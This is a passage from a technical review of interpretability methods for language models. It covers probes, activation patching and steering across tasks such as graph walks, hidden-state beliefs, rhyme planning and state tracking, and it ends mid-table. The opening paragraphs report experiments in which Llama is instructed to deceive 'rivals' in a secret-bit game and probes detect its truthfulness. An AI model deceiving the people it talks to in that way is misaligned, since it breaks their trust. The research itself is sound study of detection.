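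Refitting a probe can also create a false impression of change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instructions for the secret-bit game. Probes refitted on allies for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while one fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. But when the model had to work out the bit, a fixed probe scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Researchers should report results from both kinds of probe, and fit them on examples where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

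A direction that detects truth better may still give less control over behaviour. In one model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu steered along two directions and measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction fitted on both allies and rivals moved this rate between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering along the direction fitted only on allies, which was a much worse truth detector, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929.

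Generic questions show whether the direction has changed for everything or only for the topic of the conversation. In one variant of the chakras experiment, a user told Gemma that it was being evaluated, and the scripted reply criticised Gemma's earlier claims. The margin for chakras questions partly recovered, but the margin for generic questions fell. Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly, so the projection moved with almost no change in behaviour.

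In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in the behaviour of coding agents. They copied a long session at 12 points, asked each copy the same generic, unrelated questions and then discarded it, so that the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, responses after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like style than responses after filler, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap often appeared by the first measured point and didn't grow steadily. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the order of events in a session seems to matter little.

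A steering edit can lose its effect over a conversation because the text deteriorates, even if the direction still means the same thing. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tuned steering methods on the first reply of conversations with Qwen3-8B, then kept them on for 20 turns. With a mean-difference vector, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself.

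To avoid this problem, an experimenter could copy an unedited conversation at several turns and apply the edit only to the next reply, using edits of equal size in random directions as a control. If the edit kept its effect while the projection drifted, the direction could still be used to steer behaviour, though the drift itself might have no effect on it. If the effect changed sign, as it did after the chakras conversation, the experimenter could no longer assume that raising the projection has the same effect at every turn.

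## Information that builds up over the text but is not used

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations more accurately with every token even if the fact never affects the output. If editing the fact in the activations doesn't change the output, the fact may be unused by any later computation. But the model may instead read the same fact from another token or layer, or use it only under some conditions, such as one prompt format or one kind of data. A single failed edit can't distinguish these cases, but experiments with word graphs, hidden random processes and rhyming couplets can partly do so.

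### Walks on a graph of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of unrelated words. Each word stood for a point on a hidden graph, such as a four-by-four grid, and each next word was chosen at random from the neighbours of the one before. The model gradually learned to predict valid neighbours. Park and colleagues averaged the layer-26 activations for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With the four-by-four grid, the 16 plotted averages formed a grid after enough steps. The researchers concluded that this reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

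Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such a map once the walk is over. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. To measure the quality of the map, they computed

energy = Σ A_ij·‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words lie in a row on the graph and their activations are 0, 1 and 2. The energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1 instead, it rises to 0.83. A low energy therefore means that neighbours have similar activations. A second measure was the correlation between distances in activation space and distances on the graph.

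Lepori and colleagues then presented the walks in two ways. In the prefilled condition, they put the walk in the model's unfinished reply, so the next token continued it directly. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so the model had to answer after the special tokens that separate the two turns. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition.

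The map was about equally good in both conditions, with a ratio close to 1 on both measures, and the small difference favoured the instruction condition. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help either. A poor map therefore can't explain the failure. However, Lepori and colleagues measured the map at the words of the walk, not at the token where the model answers, and they didn't edit any activations. Their result shows that a good map isn't enough for a good answer, but it doesn't show whether the map contributes when the answer is right.

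In a harder task, the models saw the walk and then a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. On the four-by-four grid, they applied this rule to a new word with about 40% accuracy. Picking at random among the words two moves away would give 25%, so the models seem to have used the layout a little. They also reached about 40% on a one-row rule, but picking any neighbour from the walk would already give 33%.

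Accuracy was much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, above 75% for some models, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. The activations also reflected the grid less well at the words in the examples than at the same words in the walk, which suggests that the map did not carry over well to the examples, where the model needed it. Reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

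### Whether the map is a by-product

The models may not need a map to predict the next word in a walk. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism that uses two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the word after it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed. If "milk" once followed "apple", these heads make "milk" a more likely prediction the next time "apple" appears. In a walk, any word that followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying always gives a valid answer.

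Arditi switched off different heads in Llama-3.1-8B by setting their outputs to zero:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid visible in activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Without the induction heads, the model still represented the grid but lost most of its ability to do the task. The previous-token heads could produce this representation by mixing each word's activation with that of a neighbour. If the words in a long line start with orthogonal unit vectors, adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours gives adjacent words a cosine of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and words further apart 0. The vectors then reflect the layout, although nothing has used it to make a prediction. Arditi did the same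 with random vectors on the four-by-four grid, and one round of mixing was enough to make the grid visible.

Copying would also explain the difference between Lepori and colleagues' prompts. In the prefilled condition, the latest token is the last word of the walk, so the induction heads can look up what followed it earlier. In the instruction condition, the latest token is part of the conversation's formatting, and looking up what followed it doesn't give a neighbour. If so, the map could be equally good in both conditions without affecting the model's answers in either.

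Arditi's account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many steps, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Interventions on the map also suggest it has some effect. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the map. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. With 32 copying heads switched off, the probability was 28%, and removing the map as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

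The random subspace is a weak control. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so three random directions contain very little of their variation, whereas the map lies along the directions in which the words differ most. Removing those directions may also leave later layers with less information about the current word. A better control would remove three other directions that separate the words equally well but don't reflect the grid.

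Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They patched the latest token's activation from a grid walk into a ring walk that ended at the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, even for neighbours that had never followed that word in the ring walk. But after 1,400 steps the grid walk had almost certainly included those transitions many times, so the patched activation could have carried predictions the model had copied from earlier in the grid walk.

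Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses some general information about the graph. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the model's predictions towards the grid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels did almost nothing. But the effect was modest, with steering at five times the natural difference recovering 45% of the contrast between the two graphs. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph both contribute.

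The shape of the trajectory changes during a walk too. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between successive steps of the trajectory in Gemma-2-27B. As the walk got longer, the trajectory became straighter and the scores of valid neighbours rose. The two correlated at 0.99, but across only five context lengths, and any two quantities that increase with context would correlate strongly. When the model answered questions after a few worked examples, the trajectory through its answers did not become consistently straighter. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on straightness, so it may be another by-product.

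One version of the experiment also gave evidence against pure copying. Each point of the graph could appear as any of four related words, and the walk left out some word pairs entirely. The model still favoured those pairs when they were valid. But the four words had similar meanings, so copying that treats similar words alike might produce the same result.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each step produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation.

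Suppose there are two states, X and Y. The state stays the same with a probability of 0.9 and switches otherwise. X produces the letter A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and Y does the reverse. If b is the belief in X after the last observation, the belief before the next one is

b′ = 0.9·b + 0.1·(1 − b)

After an A, Bayes' rule gives

b = 0.7·b′ / [0.7·b′ + 0.3·(1 − b′)]

and after a B, 0.3 and 0.7 change places. Starting from even odds, the sequence A, A, B gives:

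| Observation | Belief in X before | Belief in X after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The earlier As still count, so the chance that the next letter is A is now 0.52. A bigram predictor, which uses only the last letter, would put it at 0.44 and predict a different letter.

History matters much less if the state changes faster and the letters are more reliable indicators of it. With a 0.75 chance of staying and letters that match the state 95% of the time, the same sequence gives a belief of 0.13. The chance of another A is then 0.33 given the full history and 0.30 given only the last letter.

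Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied both situations in Qwen3-1.7B, using processes with four states and four symbols. They call the slow, noisy kind belief-dominated and the fast, clear kind observation-dominated. A probe on the eight main directions of the activations predicted the ideal belief. To test whether the model used this information, Dai and colleagues took 1,024 pairs of histories with different most likely states. They ran the model on one history and edited the latest token's activation with information from the other. They used three edits:

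- replacing the whole residual stream at one layer
- replacing only its eight main directions
- making the smallest change that caused the probe to report the other history's belief.

An edit succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one that the other history's belief implies.

All three edits could redirect the output in both kinds of process, so the model uses information in these directions. But in the belief-dominated process, edits in layers 0 to 2 failed even when they replaced the whole residual stream, although the probe was already accurate there. They probably failed because later layers collect the history again from earlier tokens, which still hold the original observations. In the observation-dominated process, the last observation is nearly enough by itself, so an early edit can succeed.

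In another test that supports this explanation, Dai and colleagues left the latest token alone and replaced the activations of the tokens before it. Replacing one had almost no effect, but replacing four to six often transferred the other history's prediction, especially when the observations were noisy. The early belief at the latest token may therefore be meaningful but redundant, because the model can rebuild it from the preceding tokens. In other settings, writing a counterfactual state into a model can change what follows, but only if the edit comes after the model has finished assembling that state.

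The bigram prediction shows that a model's use of information can depend on the data. A probe could easily read this prediction in both processes, but editing it changed the output almost as much as editing the ideal belief did in the observation-dominated process, and hardly at all in the belief-dominated one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model bypasses bigram statistics when it needs a longer history. Part of this difference could come from the size of the edit. In a noisy process, bigram predictions vary little from one letter to the next (0.56 and 0.44 in the example above), so the smallest edit that changes the probe's reading may be too small to affect the output.

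Of the candidates tested, a predictor that combines several recent observations had the strongest effect across both processes. The model may therefore approximate the belief from a short window of observations without updating it step by step.

### When replacing the whole activation fails

In the same experiments, the probe also predicted the ideal belief well in OLMo-2-1B, but none of the edits worked, including replacing the full residual stream. The failure of the full replacement is a much stronger negative result than a failed steering vector, because a wrong choice of direction can't explain it.

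What the failure means depends on the layer. In early layers, the model could recover the original history from other tokens, as Qwen seems to do. After the last layer, no attention remains to bring that history back, so replacing the whole activation makes the output identical to the other run's. Dai and colleagues report that the intervention "fails entirely". If that includes the last layer, then the patch did transfer OLMo's ordinary prediction for the other history, but that prediction didn't match the ideal belief used to score it.

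On this reading, OLMo's activations contain enough information to compute the belief, but the model doesn't use it to make the right prediction. This is consistent with the OLMo models' behaviour, since they did worst of the four families tested and got worse on long sequences. It would help to know how often OLMo's unpatched predictions agree with the belief, because no full patch after the last layer could have a higher success rate than that.

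A probe can also be accurate simply because the belief is easy to compute from recent observations. In the two-letter example, a probe could estimate b fairly well from an activation that stored only the last few letters, even if the model never combined them.

### Rhymes at the line break

To complete a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where the model holds this constraint. If the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the rhyme could come from the activation at "fright" or from the one at the line break, where the model could select a word such as "night" before starting the second line.

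Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the final word of the second line, then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. For example, they replaced the activation at "fright" with one from the same line ending in "fear" instead, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They generated 20 lines for each of five pairs of prompts.

In the largest model of each family (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B), the probes were much more accurate at the last word and the line break than at the words the model wrote afterwards. The advantage of the line break also tended to grow with model size. In Gemma, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. On this evidence alone, all three large models would appear to plan at the line break.

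Patching gave a different picture. These are the results when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one position:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word, % | New rhyme after patching the line break, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30, its effect dropped sharply and the line break's effect rose, peaking at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48 to 78%). This shift happens across layers, before the model has written any of the second line. In Qwen and Llama, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

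A few attention heads carry much of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked Gemma's heads by how much they attend from the line break to the last word, and the top five were all in layers 28 and 30. They then changed only the last word's activation, recorded what these five heads sent to the line break, and inserted that into an otherwise unedited run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, 90% as often as with the best single-layer patch of the full activation. Patching random heads instead had no effect. This also explains why editing the last word works only until the heads have copied its information.

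In Qwen and Llama, the rhyme information at the line break is relevant to the task, but the output is controlled by the same information at the last word before the break. The model can attend to that word whenever it needs the rhyme, so a second copy at the line break adds little. The second copy might still act as a backup, which an experimenter could test by preventing later tokens from attending to the last word. If the next line still rhymed, and patching the line break now changed the rhyme, the copy would be usable but normally unnecessary.

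Steering gave the same result as patching in all three large models. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40, using a difference-in-means vector, produced the new rhyme 85 to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in Qwen or Llama. The main uncertainty is how far the finding generalises, because it rests on only five pairs of prompts. Size alone can't explain the result in Gemma-3-27B, since the larger Llama doesn't show it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also found that steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, an older and smaller model, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

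### Whether a rhyme shapes the line before it

An early activation that determines the rhyme may not affect the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard for planning, in which a representation of a future word has to influence all the tokens leading to that word. In its example, the first line of a couplet about a carrot ends in "grab it". A model normally finished the couplet with "like a starving rabbit", but suppressing its "rabbit" features made it write "a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

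Hanna and Ameisen tested this more systematically in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and steered towards a new one. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended in the new rhyme. To check whether the earlier words in the second line had helped set up that rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and steered versions and had the steered model fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the words it had written under steering.

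The rhyme information in these models therefore affects the last word but doesn't clearly guide the words leading up to it. A probe might detect the rhyme throughout the line, and its readings would look like a plan unfolding, but the model may use the information only at the end. If so, editing the rhyme information halfway through the line would do nothing unless the edit lasted until the last word or replaced the source the model reads from when it produces that word.

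### Events later in a story

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested predictions further ahead in the text. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of at least the next four events, which had not yet been written, better than a constant guess did.

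Much of this information may come from the story so far rather than from a plan. For example, a story about a feud makes later quarrels likely whether or not the activations encode a plan for them. Jung and colleagues trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the text alone. The activation probes clearly outperformed these predictors for the next event, but not for any later one.

They then added the probe's direction for "the next event changes a relationship" at every token. In a pilot with 30 stories per setting, they measured how far this changed the share of such events. The strengths are multiples of the projection's natural standard deviation:

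| Strength | OLMo-3.1-32B, towards | OLMo-3.1-32B, away | Gemma-4-31B, towards | Gemma-4-31B, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +12 | −5 | 0 | +2 |
| 8 | +8 | −9 | −12 | −14 |
| 16 | +13 | −26 | −24 | −24 |
| 32 | +31 | −33 | −26 | −26 |

*(Changes in percentage points)*

In OLMo, the edit could both raise and lower the share, and a larger run with 100 stories per setting confirmed this. At a strength of 16, the share rose by 17 points or fell by 24, depending on the direction of the edit. The edit also affected the other types of event, so it was not selective.

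The probes were more accurate in Gemma than in any other model, but steering in either direction made these events rarer because the stories degenerated. Steering at a strength of 4 changed little. At a strength of 8, annotations marked 22 of 30 stories as degenerate in one direction and 29 in the other, and at 16 no story contained a recognisable event.

This failure doesn't show that Gemma doesn't use information about upcoming events. Random pushes of the same size left its stories intact, so later layers clearly respond to this direction, though steering along it didn't make relationships in the stories change more or less often. The direction also came from the weights of a probe, and in the experiments on truthfulness such directions often predicted well but steered poorly. Steering along the difference in means would be a better test. If that also failed at strengths that left the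 stories readable, the case for unused information would be stronger.

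## State tracking: replacing the current state changes what follows

A probe can read facts that a model never uses, as may have happened with the belief states in OLMo-2-1B. We can test whether a model uses a fact by replacing it and checking whether the next steps follow from the replacement. This requires a task with a known rule, so that each replacement has one correct consequence. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built such a task and found that editing one activation could make a model continue from a different state. Steering vectors also changed the model's answers, but apparently not by recreating its natural activation.

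### A state that depends on the order of moves

The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. There are eight states, each with two parts. The visible coordinate has four possible values and depends on which moves have occurred, but not on their order. The hidden bit depends on the order as well. (The model prints both parts, so the bit is hidden only from someone who merely tallies the moves.)

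One version of the task uses the quaternion group, which consists of 1, i, j, k and their negatives. The letter can serve as the visible coordinate and the sign as the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j, according to these rules:

i·i = j·j = k·k = −1

i·j = k, j·k = i, k·i = j

j·i = −k, k·j = −i, i·k = −j

Starting from 1, applying i and then j gives i and then j·i = −k. Applying j first gives j and then i·j = k. Both orders end at the same visible coordinate but with opposite signs. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, where the hidden bit follows slightly different rules.

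Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 11,000 examples of one to six moves, with the correct state written out after every move.

### Writing a different state into the activation

Suppose the trace (the written list of states) has correctly reached k. The experimenter leaves the text alone and edits the activation at the token for the sign, at layer 12 of 28:

h ← h + P(μ(−k) − μ(k))

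Here μ(s) is the average activation at this token when the state is s, and P keeps only the part of the difference in means that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, chosen because it separates the two signs. The edit uses this difference without rescaling it, and is called low-rank because it is confined to a few dimensions.

The text still says k, but the activation now indicates −k. The correct next state depends on which of the two the model uses:

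| Next move | Starting from k, as printed | Starting from −k, as edited |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| j | i | −i |

The next sign matched the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. In a Mistral-7B model trained the same way, the figures were 93% and 94%. With edits in a random subspace of the same size, the next sign in Qwen matched the edited state only about 2% of the time, so the model almost always continued from the printed state. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the low-rank edit.

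Shih and colleagues call the edited part of the activation a causal register, meaning that later computation reads its value and updates it by the rules of the task. Editing one dimension was enough for the quaternion version, and editing two was enough for the square version. Editing only the first of these two directions failed, although the activations varied most along it.

### More than a changed answer

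An edit could also change the model's answer just by pushing it towards writing a minus sign, which in the table would be correct after the move j but wrong after i. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves lead to different signs. The model's sign matched the move it was given more often than it matched the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the square version. The same edit therefore led to different, correct signs depending on the next move.

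A second control checked for copied answers. The prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins, so an activation taken from another run might already contain that run's next sign. The experimenters inserted an activation from a real run that was in the edited state but whose next move led to the opposite sign. Qwen followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of square cases.

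These controls rule out a fixed or copied answer, but the edit only flips the hidden bit. In both versions, flipping this bit before a move always flips it afterwards, just as i·(−k) = −(i·k). An edit that simply reversed the next sign would therefore pass every test so far. A changed sign should have the same effect in this task, so the results are good evidence that the model reads a sign from this token, but weaker evidence that it applies the move to a complete stored state.

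Changing the visible coordinate would be a harder test. If an edit changed the state from i to j, a following move i should give a plus sign instead of a minus, because i·i = −1 and i·j = k. A following move j should still give a minus, because j·i = −k and j·j = −1, so an edit that only reversed the sign would get this case wrong.

The same principle can apply when nobody knows the rule in advance. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) let a model process some text before choosing what to ask of it, such as comparing, inverting or updating what it had read. They treat two internal states as equivalent only if the model responds similarly to all of these operations, so two states that give the same answer now can still count as different.

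### When the model uses the register

A probe could read the current sign perfectly even in the original Qwen model and in one fine-tuned only on final answers, because the sign is the printed token. But in both models, the edit's effect on the next sign was no better than chance. Training on written states therefore seems to have taught the model to use information that was already there.

In the quaternion version, though, those two models had little ability to work out the *next* sign. Probes for it reached only 54% and 52% accuracy, compared with 97% in the model trained on written states. A model that can't work out the next sign will fail this test whether or not it uses the current one.

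Shih and colleagues also investigated how the edit takes effect. In the quaternion version, cutting a single attention link at layer 22, from the current sign to the position where the model predicts the next one, reduced the model's preference for the edited state over the printed one from 60 percentage points to 4. With the link cut but no edit made, the model still predicted the next sign correctly 82% of the time, so it probably has other ways to get the information. In the square version, no single link accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but a fixed set of four accounted for 69%.

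In these tests, the experimenters had supplied the trace up to the edit. When Qwen generated its own trace, they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, 46% of quaternion runs and 77% of square runs. In the quaternion runs they kept, the next sign followed the edited state 66% of the time and the final answer did so 72% of the time. In the square runs, the figures were 90% and 85%. The 66% fell short of the 70% threshold for success they had set in advance.

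Once the model has printed the altered state, the edit can also reach the final answer through the text. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) demonstrated this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* by changing printed numbers mid-calculation. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, for example, a small Qwen model then wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451. The model sometimes ignored such changes when multiplying by 1, apparently because it copied the other number.

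### Natural activations and large steering vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether steering works by recreating the activation a model would naturally have. They used function vectors, the average outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. A typical prompt gives ten English-to-Spanish translations, such as dog → perro, followed by a new word. A shuffled version pairs the same answers with the wrong words (dog → gato, cat → perro), so the examples no longer demonstrate translation.

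The experiment tried to restore the correct behaviour by editing the last token of the shuffled prompt. It used one setting for each model, chosen because steering worked well there. Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs to the past tense, with the edit after layer 7, and Llama-3.1-8B translated into Spanish, with the edit after layer 8. For each of 64 prompts, the measure was the log odds of the right answer against a wrong one from the same set of outputs. The effects below are fractions of the gain from restoring the correct prompt's activations at every layer from the edit onwards:

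| Edit at the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation restored at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change enlarged to steering strength | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Vector for the other task, same strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

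The full-strength steering vector multiplied the typical odds of the right answer by about 11 in Qwen and 9 in Llama. Restoring the natural activation at one layer raised those odds by 6% in Qwen and slightly lowered them in Llama. The vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked at these sites without putting the model into the state that a correct prompt would have produced there.

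The natural activation may have failed because the edit came too early. The edit was at layer 7 or 8, before the attention heads used to build the vectors, which are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. At that point the last token may contain little information about the task. After the edit, those heads still read the shuffled examples from the earlier tokens. Restoring the activation at a later layer might well have worked.

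The ratios of 77 and 26 also depend on the layer, because they compare a vector built from later layers with what may be a small early difference. They also include the steering coefficients of 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Without those coefficients, the vectors were only about 5 and 3 times as long as the natural change.

In Llama, only the vector for the right task clearly helped, but in Qwen the vector for the other task did at least as well. Much of the effect in Qwen therefore can't come from anything specific to past-tense verbs. Perhaps a strong push in any of several directions weakens the influence of the misleading examples.

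Shih and colleagues also added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared in all 14 cases unless they subtracted the vector late, from around layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. If the early layers had turned the vector into a lasting record of the task, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction.

### Success by an abnormal route

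The results above show that a large push can produce the right answer where the natural activation has almost no effect. This weakens an inference researchers often make from successful steering, that the model normally produces the behaviour by moving along the same direction. The inference is stronger when a push of natural size also works, as it did in the register experiment.

Even a natural-sized edit can take an abnormal route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with a tiny network. One of its units computes

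max(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, 0)

Activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first example of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone makes the network answer "A", while the two units that normally signal A stay at 0. Adding the same vector to the second example of class B also produces "A", but through one of the normal units. The success rate would be 100% even though the two answers came through different routes.

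*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly general assumptions that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one that any prompt produces. This is only a weak objection to steering, because prompts can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and even a tiny, harmless push will nearly always miss them. The same reasoning would apply to the register edit. It is more useful to measure how far an edit moves the activation and which later components respond to it.

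Shih and colleagues also compared the two kinds of edit within the quaternion task. A steering vector built from attention heads produced the intended next sign in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. The steering vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine between the two was 0.25. At most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the register's 16 dimensions, and they conclude that steering did not directly write to the register.

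That conclusion may be too strong. Multiplying 2.19 by 0.254 gives 0.56, so the steering vector moved the activation roughly 56% as far along the register edit's direction as the register edit did. The rest of the vector was large but may not have contributed to the sign change. Steering with only the part of the vector outside the register would show whether the vector also changes the sign in some other way.

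### The path that produces the state

The register edit replaces a state without the moves that would normally produce it. An activation from a single other run worked as well as an average over many, so how the model arrived at the state seems to matter little for the next step. In ordinary use, though, the moves determine which state the register holds. The edit also changes the final answer by redirecting the steps that follow.

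Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, found where a small model trained to write out its states computes each new one. At the position of the latest written state, feed-forward layers near the end of the network combined that state with the next move to produce the new state.

Without a written trace, a model may have no such chain. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Patching and probing suggested that the models combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, and that some models use a shortcut for part of the answer. For moves a to e, a model would compute the state after four moves from (ab)(cd), and the state after five from a and (bc)(de).

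In this scheme, the model computes each state from the moves rather than from the previous state, so replacing the finished fourth state would leave the fifth unchanged. Yet a probe would find the right state at every token, and a plot would look like step-by-step tracking.

The current state can also be spread over several tokens. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had models count identical items and replaced the activations of the last few items with those from a sequence of a different length. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the last eight made the model continue exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 new cases. In preliminary tests, replacing one, two or four had transferred nothing.

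The same edit partly worked on a task in which objects swap places. Dai and Fan gave Gemma-4-26B two swaps and replaced the activations for the second with those from a history that had a different first swap but the same text for the second. The model then placed an affected object where the other history would have left it in 28 to 59% of answers, depending on the setup. When the experimenters wrote back the model's own activations instead, it did so in 13 to 39%. After the edit, the model still reported the first swap correctly every time.

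The model was then allowed to reason before replying on 40 histories where this edit had changed its answer. It went back through the swaps in order and gave the true location in 38 of the 39 replies it completed. The replaced state had controlled the immediate answer, but with room to reason, the model worked out the state again from the full path, which was still in the text. In the register experiment, the prompt also still contained the full list of moves, but that model had learned to continue from its latest written state and usually did not go back to the list.

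## What a failed or successful intervention establishes

Dai and Fan's edited activations affected their model's immediate answers but seemed to have no effect on the replies it gave after reasoning about the swaps. Looking only at the later replies would have hidden the effect, so a failed edit can miss a real cause. Even when an edit succeeds, it may work for reasons unrelated to the cause the experimenter had in mind.

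An intervention may fail simply because the edit is in the wrong place, as when Ma and Rui patched the line break in models that take the rhyme from the word before it. The edit may also be too small. *Causal Tongue-Tie* found a direction that captures the difference between a causal question and the same question with cause and effect exchanged. The average projection onto this direction was 26.25 for questions that fit common sense and 24.09 for questions that contradict it. Setting the second group's projections to 26.25 raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 51.2%, but the average change was only about half the projection's natural standard deviation. With 80 questions, the experiment also couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about ten percentage points. A larger edit, to 33.83, left accuracy at 48.7%, which makes the null result more convincing.

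Redundancy and recovery are harder to detect, and neuroscientists have studied both.

### Silencing a ramp in the monkey brain

In a standard experiment on decisions, a monkey watches moving dots, judges whether they drift left or right overall, and answers by looking at one of two targets. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, describe the usual model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence e_t until the total reaches an upper or lower bound:

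X_{t+1} = X_t + e_t

This is the second toy model with noise and a second threshold. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) behave much like X. Their firing climbs when the evidence favours the target they respond to, and climbs faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion itself.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys, then silenced each with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. They used choice probability to measure how well firing predicted decisions. Choice probability is in effect the AUROC for guessing the monkey's choice from one neuron's firing when the stimulus stays the same.

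| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
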